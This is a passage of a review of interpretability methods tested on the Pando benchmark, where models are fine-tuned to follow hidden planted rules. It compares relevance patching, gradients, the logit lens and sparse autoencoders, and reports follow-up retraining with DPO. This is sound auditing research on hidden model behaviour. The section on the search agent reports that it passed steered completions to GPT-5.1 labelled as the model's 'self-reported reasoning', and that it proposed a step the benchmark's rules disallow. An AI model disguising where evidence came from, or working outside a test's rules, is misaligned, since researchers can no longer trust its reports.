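The gradient method starts from the scores, called logits, that the model gives to each possible next word. Let Δ be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The model represents each token t of the prompt as a list of numbers, its embedding eₜ. The importance of feature j is then

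$$\sum_{t\in j}\left\lVert\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial e_t}\right\rVert,$$

which adds up how steeply Δ changes when the embeddings of that feature's tokens change slightly. Unlike a bare yes/no output, Δ can keep changing where the answer stays the same, so its slopes need not vanish on either side of a threshold. The formula keeps only the size of each slope, so it doesn't show whether a feature favours yes or no.

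Relevance patching, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar (2025) introduced in *RelP*, also works backwards from the output. An ordinary gradient multiplies the local slopes of each step along the way, and in a deep network the product can be very noisy. Relevance patching replaces some of those slopes with coefficients from fixed rules for passing importance back through a layer. Some of these rules keep total importance constant from layer to layer.

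To check relevance patching, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with the slow, direct method of swapping in a component's activity from another prompt and measuring how the output changes. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for the gradient-based estimates.

The logit lens takes the model's state at the last token of the prompt after each of 26 layers and converts it into words. GPT-5.1 received the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each layer. For the used BMW, "yes" is the top token by layer 12. This shows the model's answer, which GPT-5.1 already had, but not the reason for it.

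A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's state as a few active components out of many thousands. For this car, the last-layer components that most affected the answer had descriptions such as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". Another version kept only components with car-related descriptions. Some of these mentioned condition, but others mentioned BMWs and car safety, and the list didn't show which ones mattered.

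Circuit tracing connects similar components through weighted links in a graph that runs from the prompt to the answer. In principle, this comes closest to showing how the model produces its answer. But the graphs were so large that Zhong and colleagues kept only components related to the features and cut the text to about 200,000 tokens. Circuit tracing's poor result may come partly from this filtering, or from GPT-5.1's difficulty with such long input.

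For the same car, relevance patching gave condition 7.85, price 6.82 and year 4.80, with colour last at 0.91. Condition is the right answer, but price is close behind. When a model's rule does not use these features, condition scores 2.5 on average and price scores 7.3. Condition's score for this car is about three times that average, while price's is slightly below its own.

The length of the numbers probably explains much of this difference. The method adds up scores over tokens, and the average score for unused integer features rises with the number of digits, from 2.7 for seats to 3.4 for miles per gallon, 6.9 for horsepower, 7.1 for year and 7.3 for price. GPT-5.1 did not receive these averages, and its instructions stated that features with higher scores were more likely to be in the rule.

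### Which feature it is, or whether the rule uses it

Zhong and colleagues analysed the five two-valued features in 80 car models to find out what the scores depend on. They first predicted each score from which feature it belonged to, then added the feature's value on that row, and finally whether the planted rule used the feature. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that each step explains.

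| Source of the scores | Which feature | Its value | Whether the rule uses it | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 | 0.392 |
| Gradients | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 | 0.737 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.507 |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active components | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.870 |
| Sparse autoencoder, favouring rarer components | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.651 |
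| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.994 |

The order of the steps should matter little, because the rules are random and every feature is equally likely to be in one.

A second analysis covered all ten features. For each feature, it measured how often a method's score for that feature was higher in a model whose rule uses it than in a model whose rule does not. Guessing would give 50%. Relevance patching averaged 90% and gradients 85%, while the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders were at 50% or 51%.

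These results are good evidence that the two gradient methods respond to the planted rule. They also fit the accuracy results, where relevance patching did better than plain gradients. Some of the unexplained variation may be correct, because a feature in a deep tree can matter for one car and not for another. It can't all be correct, though, because in a depth-1 model that buys cars with low fuel economy, miles per gallon scored 43.1 on one refused car and only 2.5 on an approved one, where three irrelevant features scored higher. Averaged over ten cars, miles per gallon scored 20.7, well ahead of horsepower at 9.8.

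The evidence that the other tools detect only the subject matter is weaker, because it depends on how Zhong and colleagues turned the tools' output into scores. For the logit lens, they used the score of the feature's name, such as "brand", so the analysis would miss a model state that pointed to "BMW" instead. For the sparse autoencoders, they counted descriptions that mention the feature. In the version ranked by gradient, the descriptions almost never mention any car feature, so nearly all the scores are zero. The low figures in the last row are therefore weak evidence about whether the components themselves respond to the rule. The analysis did not include circuit tracing.

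The tools may also have been out of date, because the sparse autoencoders and the circuit-tracing components came from the original Gemma model, not the fine-tuned copies. Zhong and colleagues did not retrain them because of the cost, and because training them on car data might have leaked extra answers. They see this as typical of how people use such tools, which is fair, but a better-fitted autoencoder might still have found the rule.

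The gradient methods still led when Zhong and colleagues changed the wording of the prompts, but the size of their lead and their ranking changed. On car models trained without reasons, relevance patching beat the rows alone by 6.3 points with the standard varied wording, but by only 2.2 points when training and testing used one fixed wording. When cars were written as lists of features and values, plain gradients came first with 77.9%, and relevance patching scored 76.8%.

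### An AI agent looks for something better

Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for a better method. It ran 78 experiments in about 25.5 hours for roughly $600. It started from a method that combined gradients with asking the model for its reasons, and it could change what GPT-5.1 received and the wording of the instructions. It developed its methods only on car models trained without reasons.

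| Test models | Accuracy, relevance patching | Accuracy, best method found | Field F1, relevance patching | Field F1, best method found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car purchases | 80.7% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 85.0% |
| Other two scenarios | 79.2% | 80.6% | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| Models trained on false reasons | 78.7% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 77.5% |

The margins of error on the car accuracies are more than three points, so the two-point gain could be chance. The agent ran into the same noise during the search. One version of its code scored 83.5% on a quick test of four models and 77.3% when the agent ran the test again. The agent then switched to a test of 40 models.

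Five minutes in, the agent replaced plain gradients with relevance patching. Most of the later improvements changed how GPT-5.1 used the evidence. The agent added a list of one-feature rules that fitted the ten rows well, told GPT-5.1 to check its rule against every row, and told it to "start simple". That last instruction could backfire, as it did on one depth-3 model, where GPT-5.1 stopped at a rule with two of the three features and scored 75%. More than 45 other ideas, including sparse autoencoders and attention weights, did not help.

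Another change made the evidence harder to interpret. When one feature's relevance score was far ahead of the rest, the agent started the model's reason with that feature, as in "no, because the mpg", and let the model finish the sentence. It then showed GPT-5.1 the result as the model's "self-reported reasoning". GPT-5.1 therefore received the same information twice, once as a relevance score and once as what looked like the model's own explanation.

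The final method combines relevance scores, the model's reasons and a search over simple rules, so its gain could come from the reasons or the search rather than from a better reading of the model's internal activity. Running the same instructions and rule list without the relevance scores would show how much the scores contribute. The agent also proposed changing the features of a car and asking the model again, which Pando's rules don't allow.

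### What the training had damaged

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known peculiarity. Wang and colleagues argue that it should otherwise resemble the model it came from, or results on it may not carry over to ordinary models. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* had already called for more natural model organisms. Wang and colleagues tested 80 of Pando's car models, all trained without reasons, and retrained a copy of each on the same tree using a different method. The averages below are shares of the original Gemma model's score.

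| Measure | Released models | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (multiple-choice questions) | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| Chat quality (rated by another language model) | 85.7% | 94.1% |
| Naturalness of reasoning | 46.7% | 88.0% |
| Naturalness of internal activity | 98.6% | over 99% |

To get the 46.7% figure, Wang and colleagues had the original and fine-tuned models solve the same school mathematics problems, then asked a language model judge to identify which model wrote each solution. The figure sounds worse than it is. The score is 2(1 − a), where a is the judge's accuracy, so 46.7% means the judge was right about 77% of the time. The last measure checks whether the difference between the two models' internal activity on unrelated text reveals what the training was about, which it rarely did here. Chat quality fell further for deeper trees, to 79.6% at depth 4.

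Zhong and colleagues had used supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the correct reply. For a prompt x with correct reply y⁺, it minimises −log π(y⁺ | x), where π is the model's probability. Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. It minimises

$$-\log g\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

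where π₀ is the original model, g is the logistic function and β controls how closely the new model stays to the original. Only the gap between the replies matters. Once "yes" is far enough ahead of "no" for a car that the tree approves, there is little left to gain by changing the model further.

The comparison with the original model may not be why DPO does less damage. In a separate set of medical models, Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with an added penalty for departing from the original model, and none of their measures improved by more than noise.

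Every retrained model had to reach the same 95% accuracy as the released ones. The default settings were enough for 63 of the 80 models. Of the other 17, 13 were at depth 4, and some needed a learning rate ten times higher. At that depth, the two versions therefore differ in more than the training method.

### Does the logit lens work better on a healthier model?

Wang and colleagues ran nine of Pando's methods on both versions of each model, five times each. They tested whether changes in the four measures correlated with changes in a method's accuracy. The table gives the share of variation in the accuracy changes that the four measures explain beyond what tree depth explains.

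| Method | Share explained | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
| Circuit tracing | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| Relevance patching | 0.14 | 0.024 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.09 | 0.146 |
| Asking for reasons | 0.02 | 0.761 |
| Gradients | 0.01 | 0.907 |
| Ten rows alone | 0.01 | 0.948 |

Only the first two results remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tested, and the circuit tracing result can disappear when one model is left out. For the logit lens, models that regained more general knowledge and chat quality also tended to have larger gains in rule recovery. For relevance patching, the estimate links regaining more chat quality to smaller gains in rule recovery.

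Comparing changes was a sensible choice because most methods did better on the released models with better general abilities. This held even when GPT-5.1 had only the ten rows, which the model's chat quality could not affect. Wang and colleagues attributed the pattern to simple rules, which are easier to recover and do less damage when trained in.

Using the same tree before and after removes most of that problem, but perhaps not all of it. A model with a very simple rule has little damage to repair and little room for better rule recovery, so both changes will be small, and that alone could produce a correlation. But this would probably affect other methods too, and there is no sign of it in the results for gradients and asking.

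In one depth-3 model, for example, average accuracy with the logit lens rose from 56% to 76% after retraining. The model's tree refuses about 84% of BMWs and approves about 85% of Toyotas. On six refused BMWs, brand names appeared 13 times among a layer's ten highest-scoring tokens before retraining and 64 times after. On two approved BMWs, they disappeared from the top ten. GPT-5.1 mostly wrote rules about price alone before the retraining, and mostly about brand and price after it. The variance analysis would have missed these brand names because it looked for the word "brand".

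This is still one chosen example, and Wang and colleagues describe it inconsistently. Elsewhere they report that the best one-feature rule for the same model is about 56% accurate, but based on the figures above, brand alone should predict roughly 85% of the model's answers.

An earlier result from Pando is also the opposite of what a simple link between chat quality and the logit lens's performance would predict. Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data for trees of depth 1 to 3. On those models the logit lens reached 82.8%, compared with 78.4% for the rows alone, while without mixing it had no lead. Yet when Wang and colleagues tested three of the mixed models, chat quality was about 37% below the original, far worse than in the unmixed ones. With 60 models in each group, the four-point lead may be chance.

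Evidence from other kinds of model is also mixed. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train 54 models to have harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. How well the tools worked depended strongly on the training method, and the paper reports that much of the variation remained after allowing for how strongly the models showed the quirk.

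When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models, the logit lens again worked better on the more capable ones, mainly because DPO increased ability and made the readings clearer. But in their own medical models, when chat quality was higher, a method related to the logit lens revealed less about a planted gender or age bias and more about a planted race bias.

### Which of Pando's conclusions survive

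Wang and colleagues publish only analyses of the changes, not each method's average accuracy before and after retraining. They must have those averages, which would be the most useful figures. A method could improve on some models and get worse on others, which would produce a strong correlation with no overall gain. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the gradient methods still lead on the retrained models, or whether the logit lens now beats the rows alone.

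Pando's ranking still accurately describes the released models. Its claim that the logit lens provides no reliable benefit is most in doubt, because the lens's accuracy seems to depend on how the rule was trained in. The retraining study gives no clear reason to expect a different result for sparse autoencoders. Neither the warning about the elicitation confounder nor the difficulty of depth 4 depends on the training method.

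### Models that were trained to stop talking

Retraining also raises doubts about the "no explanation" condition. Wang and colleagues show a released model that writes nothing after "because", while its retrained counterpart gives a reason. Zhong and colleagues' own example, the model that buys used cars, also writes nothing. The model that refuses cars with high fuel economy gave reasons when the search agent supplied the start of them, but on one car where the agent didn't, it stopped at "yes, because".

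Supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 one-word replies could easily cause this. If each training reply ended with the usual end-of-reply marker, the model learned to stop after one word as well as to choose the right one. DPO would do much less to teach the model to stop, because the preferred and rejected replies both end after one word and DPO trains only on the difference between them. If this explanation is right, some of the silence in Pando came from a habit of replying briefly and doesn't show that the model had no access to its rule.

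Not every model had this habit. Another released model, also trained without reasons, attempted an explanation, continuing with "it is not a 2015 black", and asking did help a little on shallow trees. One-word replies also can't explain all the damage, because Wang and colleagues tested a few models trained to give reasons, and their chat quality was still 8% to 16% below the original.

A retrained model that talks more may not explain itself better. Its training still included no true reasons for its answers, so it could give a reason about price or condition that only sounds sensible. Asking for an explanation did not help more with the models whose chat quality recovered most, though this comparison would miss an improvement shared by all 80 models. To settle the question, researchers could ask each model, before and after retraining, for a full sentence instead of ten tokens, and count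 how often the features it names are in the tree.
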